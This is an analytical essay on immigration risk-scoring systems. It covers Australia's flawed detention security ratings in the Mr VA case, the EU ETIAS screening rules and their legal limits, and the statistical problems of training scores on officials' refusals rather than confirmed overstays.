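On 11 November 2016, police in Sydney arrested an Indian man identified as Mr VA in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Mr VA v Commonwealth of Australia (Department of Home Affairs)* (2023). He was homeless, had been sleeping on trains and had no criminal record. Police alleged that a woman had seen him masturbating in a carriage two days earlier and charged him with an act of indecency and with obscene exposure. A court granted him bail that afternoon. About two hours later, immigration officials cancelled his visa because of the charges and took him to Sydney's Villawood detention centre.

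An official completed the department's community tool on 28 November. The form described the offence as an act of indecency *with* a person, but the charge was an act of indecency *towards* a person. It also stated that the charges involved violence and a minor, although the woman was 38 and nobody had alleged violence. The tool rated Mr VA a high risk to the community and recommended detention, and the official did not override it. Serco's security tool also misdescribed the proceedings and rated him high.

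The department told the Commission that it relied on police and court information. Some of those documents used a shortened offence title that contained the word "with", which explains part of the error. But the police and court information does not explain the references to violence or a minor, because none of it mentioned a minor.

The courts acquitted Mr VA of the original charges in August 2017. They convicted him of one minor offence over a separate incident. The offence carried a maximum sentence of six months in prison, and on 1 September he received a 12-month good behaviour bond. He spent three years and four months in immigration detention. Because he had caused no incidents there, the Commission concluded that an accurate form could not reasonably have produced a high rating after the September hearing. It found that his detention was arbitrary under international human rights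 law from that date.

The other rating affected his treatment in detention. Serco put him in Mackenzie, a medium- to high-security compound for high-risk detainees. He told staff several times that he was worried about being there, and reported that another man had demanded cigarettes and threatened to kill him. Serco did not move him, and other detainees then assaulted him so seriously that he needed hospital treatment. About eight months passed before Serco transferred him to a lower-security compound. The Commission found that the false rating had materially affected his placement and that moving him might have prevented the assault.

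Between September 2017 and July 2018, escorts were required to handcuff him on 17 trips. Two were to court, one was to hospital after the assault, and 14 were to counselling for survivors of torture and trauma.

A year after the assault, Mr VA obtained his assessment through a freedom-of-information request and complained. Serco acknowledged the error and lowered his rating to medium. By then its staff should have reviewed the rating about 20 times, but those reviews could not correct the error if each one started from the same wrong description. Mr VA would have spotted it immediately if he had seen the form earlier.

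### Why nobody could build a better tool

The Border Force also had doubts about the tool and hired Griffith University in late 2018. The project had three planned stages: understand the risks in detention and the available tools, find out whether a valid tool was feasible, and build it. The researchers analysed ten months of incident data and interviewed 21 people, none of them detainees. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *FOI Request FA 20/10/00855*, 18 worked for the Border Force, two for Serco and one for the health contractor.

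The researchers concluded in their late 2019 report that the tool was "not borne out of sound scientific research". The department blacked out the rest of that sentence and most of the detailed findings before releasing the report. The researchers also wrote that the Border Force's processes for identifying and managing risk met its current objectives, though some aspects needed attention.

A valid tool would give higher ratings to people who are more likely to escape or hurt someone. Checking this requires each person's rating, an accurate account of what they later did and a record of the restrictions on them at the time. Without the record of restrictions, a correct high rating could look wrong because handcuffs kept the person from escaping.

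According to a Border Force minute of March 2020, the project stopped after its first stage because the agency's data systems lacked the information needed to build or validate a tool, and the researchers knew of no existing tool that had been validated for immigration detainees. The bad records therefore distorted the current ratings and prevented the agency from developing better ones. A machine-learned model would not have solved this, because a model trained to predict "involvement in an incident" from these files would have flagged victims of attacks.

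Griffith suggested adapting a screening tool its researchers had already developed, apparently for Queensland's prison service. Border Force officials recommended pursuing this "as resources permit", because bushfires and the pandemic were occupying their staff. That was a fair reason for delay in March 2020, but nobody had changed the security tool by 2023. Jonathan Hall Spence, a lawyer for detainees, said the department had "continued using a tool that it knows to be flawed", according to the Justice and Equity Centre's *Flawed immigration detention risk assessment tool can't be upgraded*.

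Returning to unaided judgment would not obviously be better. The Griffith report cites research showing that statistical tools are usually more consistent and accurate than clinicians' impressions, but that research concerns tools whose designers tested them against outcomes.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong rating

An escape or a serious assault damages the contractor's reputation and can reduce its fee, while an unnecessarily high rating mainly harms the detainee. Australia used to fine detention companies for each escape. It had removed those fines by 2008, but its later contract with Serco still allowed deductions for poor performance, including on security.

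Let q be the chance that a high rating prevents an incident, L the cost of that incident, c the contractor's cost of extra security and h the harm to the detainee. The contractor gains from a high rating whenever

qL > c

but the rating is worthwhile overall only if

qL > c + h

Suppose q is 1 in 200, L is A$50,000, c is A$100 and h is A$1,000. All four figures are invented, and for simplicity the contractor bears the whole cost of an incident. The high rating saves A$250 on average, so the contractor gains A$150 after subtracting c, but there is an overall loss of A$850 once h is included.

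*The private harms of detention* also identifies a legal incentive for high ratings. Officers may use force that is reasonably necessary, and a high rating makes force look more reasonable if police or a court examine it later. The argument is plausible, but the article does not show that Serco inflated ratings on purpose. The department also helped create the problem by issuing the guidance that classed newcomers as high risk. Its own officials misread Mr VA's charges although they had no contract fee at stake. Officials can, however, expect more blame for releasing someone dangerous than for detaining someone harmless.

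The Border Force must approve planned uses of force, which should be a check on the contractor. In the year to September 2022, officers recorded 7,405 uses of force in centres that held about 1,500 people at a time, and more than three quarters were planned. If the Border Force relied on the same ratings when it approved the planned uses, it would not have caught errors in those ratings.

### Replies, remedies and a new contractor

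The Border Force told LSJ that the department "does not employ the use of automated decision making in immigration detention". It said the security tool is one of several assessments and takes account of a person's age, frailty, medical condition and behaviour. It also pointed to scrutiny by parliament, the Ombudsman and the Commission. Staff do make the final decisions, but in Mr VA's case people caused the error by typing in the false descriptions, and other people acted on the results.

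The Commission made seven recommendations after investigating his case, and the department accepted five in whole or in part. The Commission wanted staff with criminal-law expertise to complete the community tool, distinguish charges from convictions in assessments, and update the assessments when a case ends. These inexpensive changes would have helped Mr VA without any new model, but the Commission cannot enforce them. The department had already changed one procedure and now considers alternatives to detention at the earliest opportunity. Before March 2020, it appears to have overlooked the option of granting Mr VA a visa.

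Privacy law offers a stronger remedy, at least for inaccurate information. In *'AEZ' and Serco Group Pty Limited (Privacy)* (2023), Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, found that Serco had breached its duties to keep a person's information accurate and to explain how to complain when it refused a correction. The regulator ordered Serco to apologise in writing and pay A$1,500 in compensation. But a detainee has to know what is in the file to bring such a case, and a corrected file would still be scored with the same untested weights.

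Another company has since replaced Serco. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Australia's new immigration detention contractor must not be allowed to repeat Serco's failings* lists faulty risk ratings among the problems its lawyers had raised. No public document appears to show whether the new contractor uses the same tool.

The records may still be unreliable. In March 2026 the Ombudsman's monitors visited Villawood, where a detainee had died in January after an alleged attack by another detainee. Staff said that recorded incidents had been falling. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Post Visit Summary Villawood Immigration Detention Centre and Miowera Village (APOD)* (2026) reports that detainees and staff on the ground described bullying, assaults and fear, and that monitors saw officers fail to stop a serious fight from escalating. If staff are failing to notice or report incidents, a tool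 that counts them, which used to overrate harmless people, would now underrate some dangerous ones.

Detainees who wanted to challenge a report also faced practical obstacles. In several compounds, the boxes for complaint and request forms were empty, and some of the locked letterboxes for returning them were broken. Detainees could ask an officer for a form, but then they could not complain about that officer in confidence.

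## The EU travel authorisation system: safeguards written before launch

In 2018, European Union legislators wrote into law limits on profiling by the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which will check people who can visit Europe without a visa. The system had still not screened any travellers by December 2026. Australia's Border Force, by contrast, commissioned a review of its detention ratings six years after Serco introduced them.

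Citizens of more than 60 visa-free countries, including the UK and the United States, will need an ETIAS authorisation for short visits to 30 European countries. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), the system's purpose is to establish whether a person's presence would pose a security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk. Visitors will pay €20 and give their nationality, home address, education and occupation, among other details.

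The EU had planned to launch ETIAS in autumn 2026 but postponed it indefinitely in August, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, a separate database that records when non-EU visitors arrive and leave. In mid-October, Rowland (2026) reported in *ETIAS* that there was still no date and a 2026 launch was unlikely. The EU does not appear to have announced a date since.

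### From statistics to a flagged application

Article 33 of the regulation, in the chapter *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, defines the screening rules as an algorithm that profiles applicants by comparing their forms with "specific risk indicators". The process has five steps:

1. The ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, looks for groups of travellers with abnormal rates of overstaying, refusal of entry at the border or refusal of a travel authorisation. Member states add evidence of their own.
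2. The European Commission uses this material to specify risks, which it must review at least every six months.
3. The Central Unit turns each risk into indicators, which are combinations of personal characteristics.
4. Software compares every application with the indicators. It also searches police and border databases and a watchlist of suspects.
5. If nothing matches, the software issues the authorisation. If something does, officials in a member state review the application by hand and decide.

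ETIAS therefore resembles Canada's visitor visa triage, in that software can approve people but cannot refuse them.

The European Parliament's *Further defining security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risks* (2021) summarises the Commission decision that fills in details the first step leaves open. The Central Unit must estimate the total number of cases, identify the groups with abnormal rates and work out which characteristics those groups share. Neither the summary nor Article 33 gives a numerical threshold for "abnormal". Britain's 2011 order on visa applicants had faults, but it set thresholds that outsiders could read.

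### What Article 33 permits and what it bans

An indicator may use one or several of these characteristics:

- age range, sex and nationality
- country and city of residence
- level of education (primary, secondary, higher or none)
- current occupation, by job group

Indicators must be targeted and proportionate, and may never rely on sex or age alone. They may not use information that reveals a person's race, colour, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, beliefs or opinions, property, birth, genetic features, disability or sexual orientation, or whether the person belongs to a trade union or a national minority.

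These two lists are hard to reconcile. Education and occupation are good clues to social origin and property, as nationality often is to language. If any statistical hint counted as "revealing" a characteristic, the ban would rule out the permitted characteristics. The ban must therefore be narrower than that, but the article does not define what counts as "revealing".

Article 33 is also looser than the Dutch foreign ministry's rule that a profile cannot consist of nationality, age and sex alone. An ETIAS indicator for men aged 26 to 40 of one nationality appears lawful if the Central Unit can show it is proportionate.

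The regulation also created a Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, whose first guidance note is Frontex's *The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening rules*. The civil liberties group Statewatch reports in *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* that the note lists nationality and "country and city of residence" as examples of prohibited indicators, because they may act as proxies for colour, race or ethnic origin. This cannot be a general ban, since Article 33 expressly allows these indicators and the board cannot change the law. The note probably means that the Central Unit may not use nationality or residence where it in effect reveals an applicant's race or ethnic origin, even if nobody has recorded that information.

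The board's example is Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African American. Suppose a million Americans apply, 130,000 of them Black, and 5,000 of the applicants live in Detroit, 4,000 of them Black. Apart from the 80%, these numbers are invented. An indicator for Detroit would flag 3.1% of Black applicants and 0.1% of the others, so a Black applicant would be about 27 times as likely as another applicant to face a manual review. The Central Unit could at least try to justify that gap if people from Detroit really overstayed more than other Americans, but its case would be much weaker if the evidence was that border guards had turned more of them away.

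### How refusals can carry old habits into new rules

Of the three rates in the first step, only overstaying describes something that travellers did. The other two count officials' decisions.

In an invented example, two nationalities have 100,000 visitors each. Border guards question 20% of the first group and 2% of the second. In both groups, they refuse entry to 5% of the people they question, and 1% of the people they admit overstay.

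| | Questioned | Refused entry | Admitted | Overstayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nationality | 20,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 99,000 | 990 (1%) |
| Second nationality | 2,000 | 100 (0.1%) | 99,900 | 999 (1%) |

The first nationality has ten times the refusal rate of the second, although its visitors are no more likely to overstay. An indicator built from those refusals would apply the guards' choice of whom to question in every country in the system, including countries whose guards never made that choice.

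Once ETIAS is running, its own refusals also become evidence. The software approves applications that match nothing, so officials can refuse only people whom a check has flagged. Suppose an indicator covers all 10,000 applicants of one nationality and reviewers refuse 3% of them, while no indicator covers a second nationality and none of its applicants matches a database or the watchlist. The refusal rates would be 3% and zero, whatever the two groups are like. In practice, some people in the second group would match a database, so the gap would be smaller. The feedback loop is still more complete than the British one, because UK officers at least looked at green applications and refused a few.

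Border checks can also influence the risk indicators. Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska (2022), in *The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an authorisation can carry a flag that lets border guards make extra checks on arrival. If those checks lead to more refusals of entry, the refusals go into the Entry/Exit System and can support the next set of indicators.

### What the planned checks would have to measure

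Article 33 requires the Central Unit to assess each indicator before use and evaluate it afterwards. The Guidance Board discussed criteria for the assessments in June 2025, according to *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*, a notice from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The Board discussed both the assessments and the evaluations in April 2026, according to a later FRA notice. FRA does not specify in either notice what the Central Unit will count in these checks.

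A simple check before launch would be to rebuild each indicator from overstays alone. If the group it flags no longer stands out, the indicator was tracking officials' behaviour. The data for this check should be unusually good because visa-free visitors have so far travelled without prior authorisation. Almost everyone's outcome can be known, except for people turned away at the border. The data will become less complete after launch, when officials start refusing people before they travel.

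The weak point is the Entry/Exit System, which identifies an overstay by the absence of an exit record. If a guard or machine fails to register someone's departure, that person looks like an overstayer. Suppose two groups of visitors each have a true overstay rate of 1%, but one leaves mainly through crossings that miss 4% of departures and the other through crossings that miss 0.5%. Their apparent overstay rates would be about 5% and 1.5%, and the first group could easily seem abnormal. This may be a serious problem in the early years. Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*, reports that nine countries may delay full enforcement of the system, and FRA warns that gaps in its data may harm people in other procedures, such as asylum claims. Before relying on an overstay rate, the Central Unit should check how many people in a sample of apparent overstayers had in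 fact left.

The Entry/Exit System does not record education, occupation or home address. Until ETIAS has collected this information for some time, nobody can test whether it predicts overstaying among visa-free visitors. The first indicators will therefore probably rely on nationality, age and sex.

After launch, the most useful check would be to compare the overstay rate among people who matched an indicator but still got an authorisation with the rate among people who matched none. If the rates are similar, the indicator is probably of little use. Reviewers could also examine a random sample of unmatched applications without knowing that they were unmatched, as Canadian officers do with files that software has already approved. That would show how many refusals closer scrutiny alone produces.

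Checking for racial effects is harder, because the form does not ask about race. The Central Unit would have to bring in outside data, such as census figures for applicants' home cities. *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available* (Riehle, 2024) mentions an FRA project on the risk of discrimination in the screening algorithm, which might supply a method. However, the Central Unit will still be evaluating indicators that it wrote itself.

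### Advice and appeals

The Guidance Board is the main outside influence on that unit. According to Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*, its five members are Frontex's fundamental rights officer and representatives of Frontex's consultative forum, FRA and two EU data protection bodies. It makes regular appraisals and sends recommendations to the ETIAS Screening Board, made up of representatives of the national ETIAS offices, Frontex and the EU police agency Europol.

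The Central Unit must consult the Screening Board about indicators but need not follow its advice. The Screening Board "may" ask the Guidance Board about indicators but does not have to. An indicator could therefore go into use even if the Guidance Board concluded that it was discriminatory. However, the Guidance Board was discussing the method before any profile had affected anyone, whereas critics in Britain and the Netherlands first had to find out that nationality profiles existed.

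A traveller who is refused can appeal in the country that made the decision. Derave and her colleagues note that the national office must state a ground for refusal but apparently need not explain it. A traveller told only that the ground was "illegal immigration risk" would not know whether the problem was a past overstay, which they could dispute, or their job and home town. The Guidance Board addressed this in a second note in November 2025. *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025) reports that the note calls for clear reasons, access to the file and openness when a decision relies on algorithmic profiling. National offices that followed it would solve much of this problem. An appeal would still not help a traveller whose application matches an indicator and is approved only after their flight has left.

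Other safeguards are still missing. In a March 2026 report, Frontex warned of a growing risk that the data protection assessment for ETIAS would not be ready, because the Commission had not provided legal guidance due since 2024. The Commission did not reply when Statewatch asked about the guidance.

### The passenger-data ruling

Police in the EU screen airline passengers by automatically comparing booking data with criteria set in advance. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law does not allow this screening to use self-learning systems that can change those criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The court was concerned that such a system may be too opaque for anyone to tell why it picked out a passenger, which would deprive that passenger of an effective remedy.

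The ruling seems narrower than Statewatch's reading, which is that AI must be kept out of identifying risk criteria. Software could still search old records for promising combinations, and officials could then review the results and set fixed rules, much as Canada's immigration department did with its decision tree. The court was interpreting the passenger-data law, not the ETIAS regulation, but its reasoning should carry over because refused ETIAS applicants have the same right to a remedy.

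eu-LISA, the agency that builds the EU's border databases, has said that ETIAS may use AI. According to Statewatch, an eu-LISA report suggests that AI tools could handle the whole decision to class someone as a risk. That would be hard to reconcile with both the ruling and the requirement for manual review.

Excluding self-learning software would make the indicators easier to challenge, but it would not correct their target, because people can also write rules that copy past refusals.

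A newer case may deal with the objective itself. The Belgian group La Ligue des Droits Humains is contesting Belgium's law on ETIAS, which defines a security risk so broadly that it includes threats to a member state's international relations. The EU court must decide whether this definition breaches the principle that authorities may process personal data only for specified purposes. The group's lawyer, Catherine Forget, calls the notion of risk "very badly defined". If she is right, the Central Unit will struggle to show that any security indicator works, because it won't be clear what the indicator should find.

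### Parallel indicators for visa applicants

The EU plans to use the same method on people who do need a visa. A 2021 reform of the Visa Information System, the shared database of visa applications, adds screening rules that Derave and colleagues say mirror those in ETIAS. These rules would apply to the kind of applicants the Dutch system already sorts, so both a national and a European system could profile the same person for the same trip.

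Missing outcomes are a much bigger problem for visa applicants than for visa-free travellers, because visa refusals are common. Suppose that officials refuse 10 of 1,000 visa-free travellers and that 50 of the 990 they admit overstay. If officials had admitted everyone, the overstay rate would have been between 5% and 6%. If they instead refuse 300 of 1,000 visa applicants and 35 of the 700 they admit overstay, the rate among those admitted is still about 5%, but the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%. A careful analyst could build a defensible risk indicator from the first set of records, but one built from the second would depend mostly on assumptions about the people who were refused.

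### When the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes certain migration tools as high-risk. They include AI systems that public authorities use to assess the security, irregular migration or health risk a traveller poses, and those that help officials examine applications for visas, asylum or residence permits. High-risk systems must meet requirements including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 put the date back to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

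AI in the large EU databases, including ETIAS and the Visa Information System, has a separate, longer timetable for complying with the AI Act. If it is in operation before 2 August 2027, it need not comply until the end of 2030. The Commission's first draft of the Act was weaker and would have exempted such systems indefinitely unless a later law significantly changed their design or purpose. Klurman (2026) reported in July, in *EU delays ETIAS ‘visa’ system, again*, that ETIAS had been postponed until 2027. The delay could have a useful side effect, because a launch late that year would miss the cut-off for the grace period.

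This matters only if the screening rules count as AI. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and the Central Unit could write every indicator by hand. The Dutch foreign ministry is already in this position, since its inventory did not class its visa profiling as high-risk AI. An agency that avoids machine learning because of the passenger-data ruling may therefore also avoid the Act's data-quality requirements, even if it draws its rules from the same refusal records.

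## Could a better target be found?

The table compares nine of the systems. ICE's extreme vetting plan of 2017 is missing because nobody built it.

| System | What the agency must establish | What the system scores or predicts | Source of the labels | Role of nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Streaming Tool | Whether a visitor will obey visa conditions | Likelihood of refusal | Refusals and recorded breaches | A listed nationality meant a red rating |
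| Dutch IOB | Whether an applicant poses a risk, such as illegal stay | The applicant's own record and resemblance to past applications | Visa files and other agencies' records | One factor in a profile of at least three |
| Canada's visitor visa triage | Whether a visitor will leave on time | An officer's approval | Past approvals and refusals | Separate models for China, India and everywhere else |
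| UK marriage triage | Whether a relationship is genuine | Resemblance to past sham cases | Officials' findings | The Home Office denies using it |
| UK IPIC | Which case to act on next | A match with rules written by staff | None | Not published |
| US Risk Classification Assessment | Whether a released person would flee or endanger others | Points, later adjusted to supervisors' decisions and enforcement priorities | None at first, later overrides | Not among the main factors |
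| US Hurricane Score | Whether a person will attend hearings and report for removal | "Absconding", without a published definition | Records of people no longer in the programme | Not among the published variables |
| Australian security ratings | Whether a detainee will escape or hurt someone | Recorded incidents and criminal history | None; the inputs are mostly incident reports | Not a heading, but staff apparently used it in one override |
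| EU ETIAS | Security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk | Membership of a group with abnormal rates | Overstays and officials' refusals | A permitted indicator |

In every system that has labels, immigration officials produced at least some of them. The role of nationality varies much more, and it does not correspond to whether a system had the wrong target. Canada's model and the American detention tool both had the wrong target, though neither had a nationality list.

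The systems also differ in whether a better target exists. Leaving a country, missing a hearing and escaping from custody are events with a date, and someone other than the official who made the original decision can record them. No such event shows whether a couple's relationship is genuine, so the Home Office can improve its investigations but still needs them as a source of labels. With IPIC, the department would first have to decide what makes an action "suitable".

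### What exit records can measure

To predict overstaying instead of refusals, a visa department has to match each arrival with a departure. Airlines and shipping companies send US border officials a list of everyone on board, and the government fines them for mistakes (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, *Entry/Exit Overstay Report*, 2025). Departures are harder to track at land borders because people leave by car or on foot. Canada shares its records, however, so an entry to Canada counts as an exit from the United States.

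The last British figures, in the Home Office's *Fifth report on statistics relating to exit checks* (2020), cover 1.9 million visas that expired in the year to March 2020 without an extension. Of the holders, 95.2% left on time and 0.4% left late. The department found no matching departure for the other 4.4%, so the overstay rate was between 0.4% and 4.8%. If a model labelled both the late leavers and the unmatched people as overstayers, more than nine in ten of those labels would be unconfirmed.

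Many people with no matched departure record have probably left the UK. The Home Office's *Report on statistics being collected under exit checks programme* gives the examples of dual nationals who travel on two passports and people whose names appear differently in different systems. When the Home Office later added European citizens' travel records, it could match more departures. The UK's statistics office assumes in its migration estimates that a person with no recorded final departure left when their visa ended (ONS, 2026).

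These gaps could easily produce a misleading nationality profile. The Home Office's *Second report on statistics being collected under exit checks* describes on-time departure rates for the ten largest nationalities in 2016/17 as fairly similar, ranging from 94.3% for Chinese visa holders to 98.6%. But the share without a recorded on-time departure ranged from 1.4% to 5.7%, a fourfold difference. If most of those people were simply unmatched, as in 2020, the difference could largely reflect how well the systems handle different names and passports.

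Overstay figures also shrink as records are updated. US officials counted 482,954 suspected overstayers still in the country at the end of September 2024, but by early February later departures and changes of status had reduced the number to 427,204. NFAP's *Analysis of DHS Overstay Report* (2025), a policy brief from an American research foundation, reports that an earlier overstay rate for holders of US visitor visas fell from 6.94% to 3.87% over 15 months. It argues that the June 2025 travel ban greatly overstated overstaying by using the early figures. An analyst should therefore wait a year or more before labelling anyone an overstayer, and keep unmatched people in a separate category.

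The expiry date on a visa can also be misleading. Under UK law, someone who applies in time for an extension is not an overstayer while waiting for the decision, and ICIBI found errors in how the Home Office recorded this status. Exit statistics also count a visitor who works illegally but leaves on time as compliant.

Confirmed overstays are still a much better target than refusals, but they exist only for people whom officers admitted.

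### Random checks

An agency can find out what its fast track misses by fully examining a random sample of the cases on it. Suppose officials examine 1,000 such cases and find 30 breaches, a rate of 3%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011

where p is the breach rate and n is the number of cases. The estimate is therefore within about 1.1 percentage points of the true rate, which probably lies between 1.9% and 4.1%.

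This would take little extra work. At the Croydon visa office's 2017 targets, treating 1,000 green applications as red would have taken about 27 extra working days. CARS, the current British routing tool, put about 3.3 million visit applications on its non-complex track in 18 months, and 1,000 applications would be 0.03% of that total.

However, the sample is too small to compare nationalities. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants came from one country and three of them broke the rules, the true rate for that country could plausibly be from under 1% to over 8%. An agency would need about 1,500 cases from each of two countries to have a four-in-five chance of telling a 3% breach rate from a 5% one.

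Differences between officers can help show what refused applicants would have done, which random checks do not reveal. Suppose a department assigns files at random, and a strict officer admits 60% of applicants while a lenient one admits 90%. Comparing their numbers of overstayers shows roughly how the applicants whom only the lenient officer would admit behave. Lakkaraju and colleagues, who named the selective labels problem, built a test on this idea. The comparison still leaves out the 10% whom even the lenient officer refuses.

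Amnesty International, a human rights organisation, objects in *Automating Suspicion* (2026) to using random samples to justify profiles. It argues that such samples remove the bias that comes from choosing whom to check, but not the bias in what officials record, and that a correlation does not explain why a characteristic should matter. These are good reasons not to treat a sample as proof that a profile is fair. They matter less when an agency only wants to count the breaches it misses, because that requires no theory of why people break rules.

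Amnesty would replace profiles with random selection, which gives everyone the same chance of a check. If the profile works, random selection will find fewer breaches. With a 3% breach rate, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 breaches, while 1,000 checks chosen by a profile with a 9% success rate would find 90. But an agency cannot know that its profile finds those extra 60 until it has run some random checks for comparison.

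### Removing nationality from the score

In Britain, a passport alone could produce a red rating. Removing nationality from the score prevents this and removes the most obvious ground for a claim of direct discrimination. But the new score can still reproduce past decisions about nationality through other details.

Suppose officers once refused 40% of 1,000 trustworthy applicants from one country and 5% of 1,000 from another. Everyone they admitted went home on time, and all 2,000 people now apply again. A rule that fast-tracks people with a clean travel record would send 400 applicants from the first country to the slow track and 50 from the second. These shares match the old refusal rates, even though the rule uses no nationality data. The interim British system of 2020 ignored nationality but favoured people who had recently travelled to the UK, so it could have had a similar effect.

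Removing every proxy is rarely realistic. Amnesty describes an audit of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, which had used three criteria to select students for checks on grant misuse. The auditors found no statistical support for two of them, age and type of education. The third, distance from the parents' home, predicted misuse, but they judged it unsuitable because it was so closely tied to migration background. If a visa department applied that standard to country of residence, language and travel history, it might have few useful details left. Removing such details could also make the score less accurate for a minority, as with age differences in the British marriage tool.

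The auditors could detect the DUO proxy only because data on students' migration background existed. For the same reason, a visa department that removes nationality from its score should keep it in its records. The department can hide the field from the scoring software and show it to auditors.

Ethnicity data often do not exist, and Amnesty warns against relying too heavily on statistics in such cases. Its example is a tax authority that targets people with low incomes and high healthcare costs. This will catch people with chronic illnesses, and no statistical study is needed to see that.

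### Outcome tests

An outcome test compares hit rates between nationalities, because a gap in scrutiny does not by itself prove unfairness. The hit rate is the share of scrutinised people whom officials find to have broken a rule, such as the share of scrutinised couples whose marriages are found to be shams. A lower hit rate for one nationality suggests that officials scrutinise its members on weaker evidence.

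The test can fail if the officers who check people also decide what counts as a breach. In this invented example, officers check 1,000 people in each group and find 90% of the real breaches. They also wrongly record a breach for 1% of compliant people in group A and 6% in group B.

| | Real breaches | Detected | Wrongly recorded | Apparent hit rate | True breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 90 | 9 | 9.9% | 10% |
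| Group B | 50 | 45 | 57 | 10.2% | 5% |

Officials need much less evidence to pick someone from group B, but the scrutiny looks fair because the apparent hit rates are almost equal. More than half of the breaches they record in that group are false. A visa refusal can mislead in the same way, since the officer decides it. A departure record or a bank's confirmation that a statement is forged is a better target because it is outside the officer's control.

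Hit rates can also differ without bias. If officials check everyone with more than a 10% chance of a breach, and one nationality includes a few people with a very high chance, that nationality will have a higher hit rate even though everyone faces the same threshold. Comparing only people just above the threshold avoids most of this problem.

Even a score that passes the test can put an unequal burden on compliant people. Suppose 10% of one group and 5% of another break the rules. If the score catches 60% of the offenders in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group are offenders, it flags 6.7% of compliant people in the first group and 3.2% in the second. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites theorems showing that when groups break the rules at different rates, a score whose ratings mean the same thing in each group cannot also be wrong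 about compliant people equally often.

### The case against predicting at all

Wang and her colleagues define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and basing a decision on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight in detail, including COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. None of the eight was an immigration system. They looked for seven flaws and found some evidence of each in all eight, though more than half of the 56 entries in their table rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which they attribute partly to developers' secrecy.

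Two of the flaws would remain even with a better target. First, a good prediction does not show what to do about it. If someone is likely to miss a hearing, helping them get to court may work better than detaining them, but a flight-risk score does not measure the effect of either. Second, people's futures are hard to predict. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, but it was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise, and a simple formula using two facts did about as well.

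The definition excludes hand-written rules and models that copy officials' past decisions, so the argument does not directly cover the British nationality list, the American detention tool or Canada's visa model. Retraining Canada's model to predict overstaying would correct the target but bring the model within the definition. Replacing machine learning with fixed categories, one of the suggested alternatives, would not be enough either, because the British nationality list was a fixed category.

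They would require developers to show that a system avoids the seven flaws, but do not call for a complete ban. The standard would be stricter when a government uses the system, when the consequences are severe, and when people cannot turn to another decision-maker. Immigration detention meets all three conditions. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) similarly proposes questions about whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. ICE's plan to predict who would contribute to society would have failed on both questions.

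Amnesty International goes further and wants governments to ban risk profiling in migration, policing and social security. The ban would cover hand-written rules as well as learned models, even when a person makes the final decision. Amnesty argues that profiles always flag some innocent people and miss some guilty ones, and that extra scrutiny treats people as suspects because of what others did. It also finds little published evidence that profiling works. A Dutch state commission, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, came to a similar conclusion in *Principes voor profilering* (May 2026) and recommended alternatives such as random selection.

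On its own, Amnesty's argument about errors would count against any general rule, since every such rule includes some people it should leave out and misses others. The lack of evidence that profiling works is a stronger reason to stop using it, because the agencies that say it works are the ones that could test it.

### Officers make predictions too

Unlike a welfare investigator, who checks whether someone has already broken a rule, a visa officer has to predict whether an applicant will break one. Banning scores would leave that prediction to officers, unless legislators replaced the prediction with conditions that applicants could prove they met.

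Wang and her colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased. ICE officers' behaviour before the 2016 election and Canada's sudden rise in refusals in 2024 illustrate the inconsistency. An agency can also correct a formula faster than it can retrain thousands of officers, but it can make one worse just as quickly, as ICE did in its 2017 update.

The best general evidence for statistical prediction comes from studies that compare formulas with clinicians, the kind the Griffith review cited in Australia. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review of 56 years of these studies, in which Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that formulas had a modest advantage. Such studies offer as little support for a score that predicts refusals as they did for Australia's untested ratings.

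Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud is among the best evidence on the other side. According to Amnesty, the city spent five years and hundreds of thousands of euros on the model, tested it extensively for bias and consulted welfare recipients. In a real-world pilot, the model was still biased and no more effective than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it. The pilot shows only that the model did not improve on the caseworkers, who may themselves have been unfair or inaccurate.

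None of the immigration agencies in the table appears to have published a comparable trial. A visa department could run one by randomly assigning applications to its score, to a short list of published rules or to random selection for scrutiny, then comparing waiting times, refusals and confirmed overstays. A method that refused fewer people without increasing overstays would clearly be better. A trial would be much harder to justify for detention, where people assigned to the stricter method could lose months of freedom.

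## Which forms of oversight changed anything?

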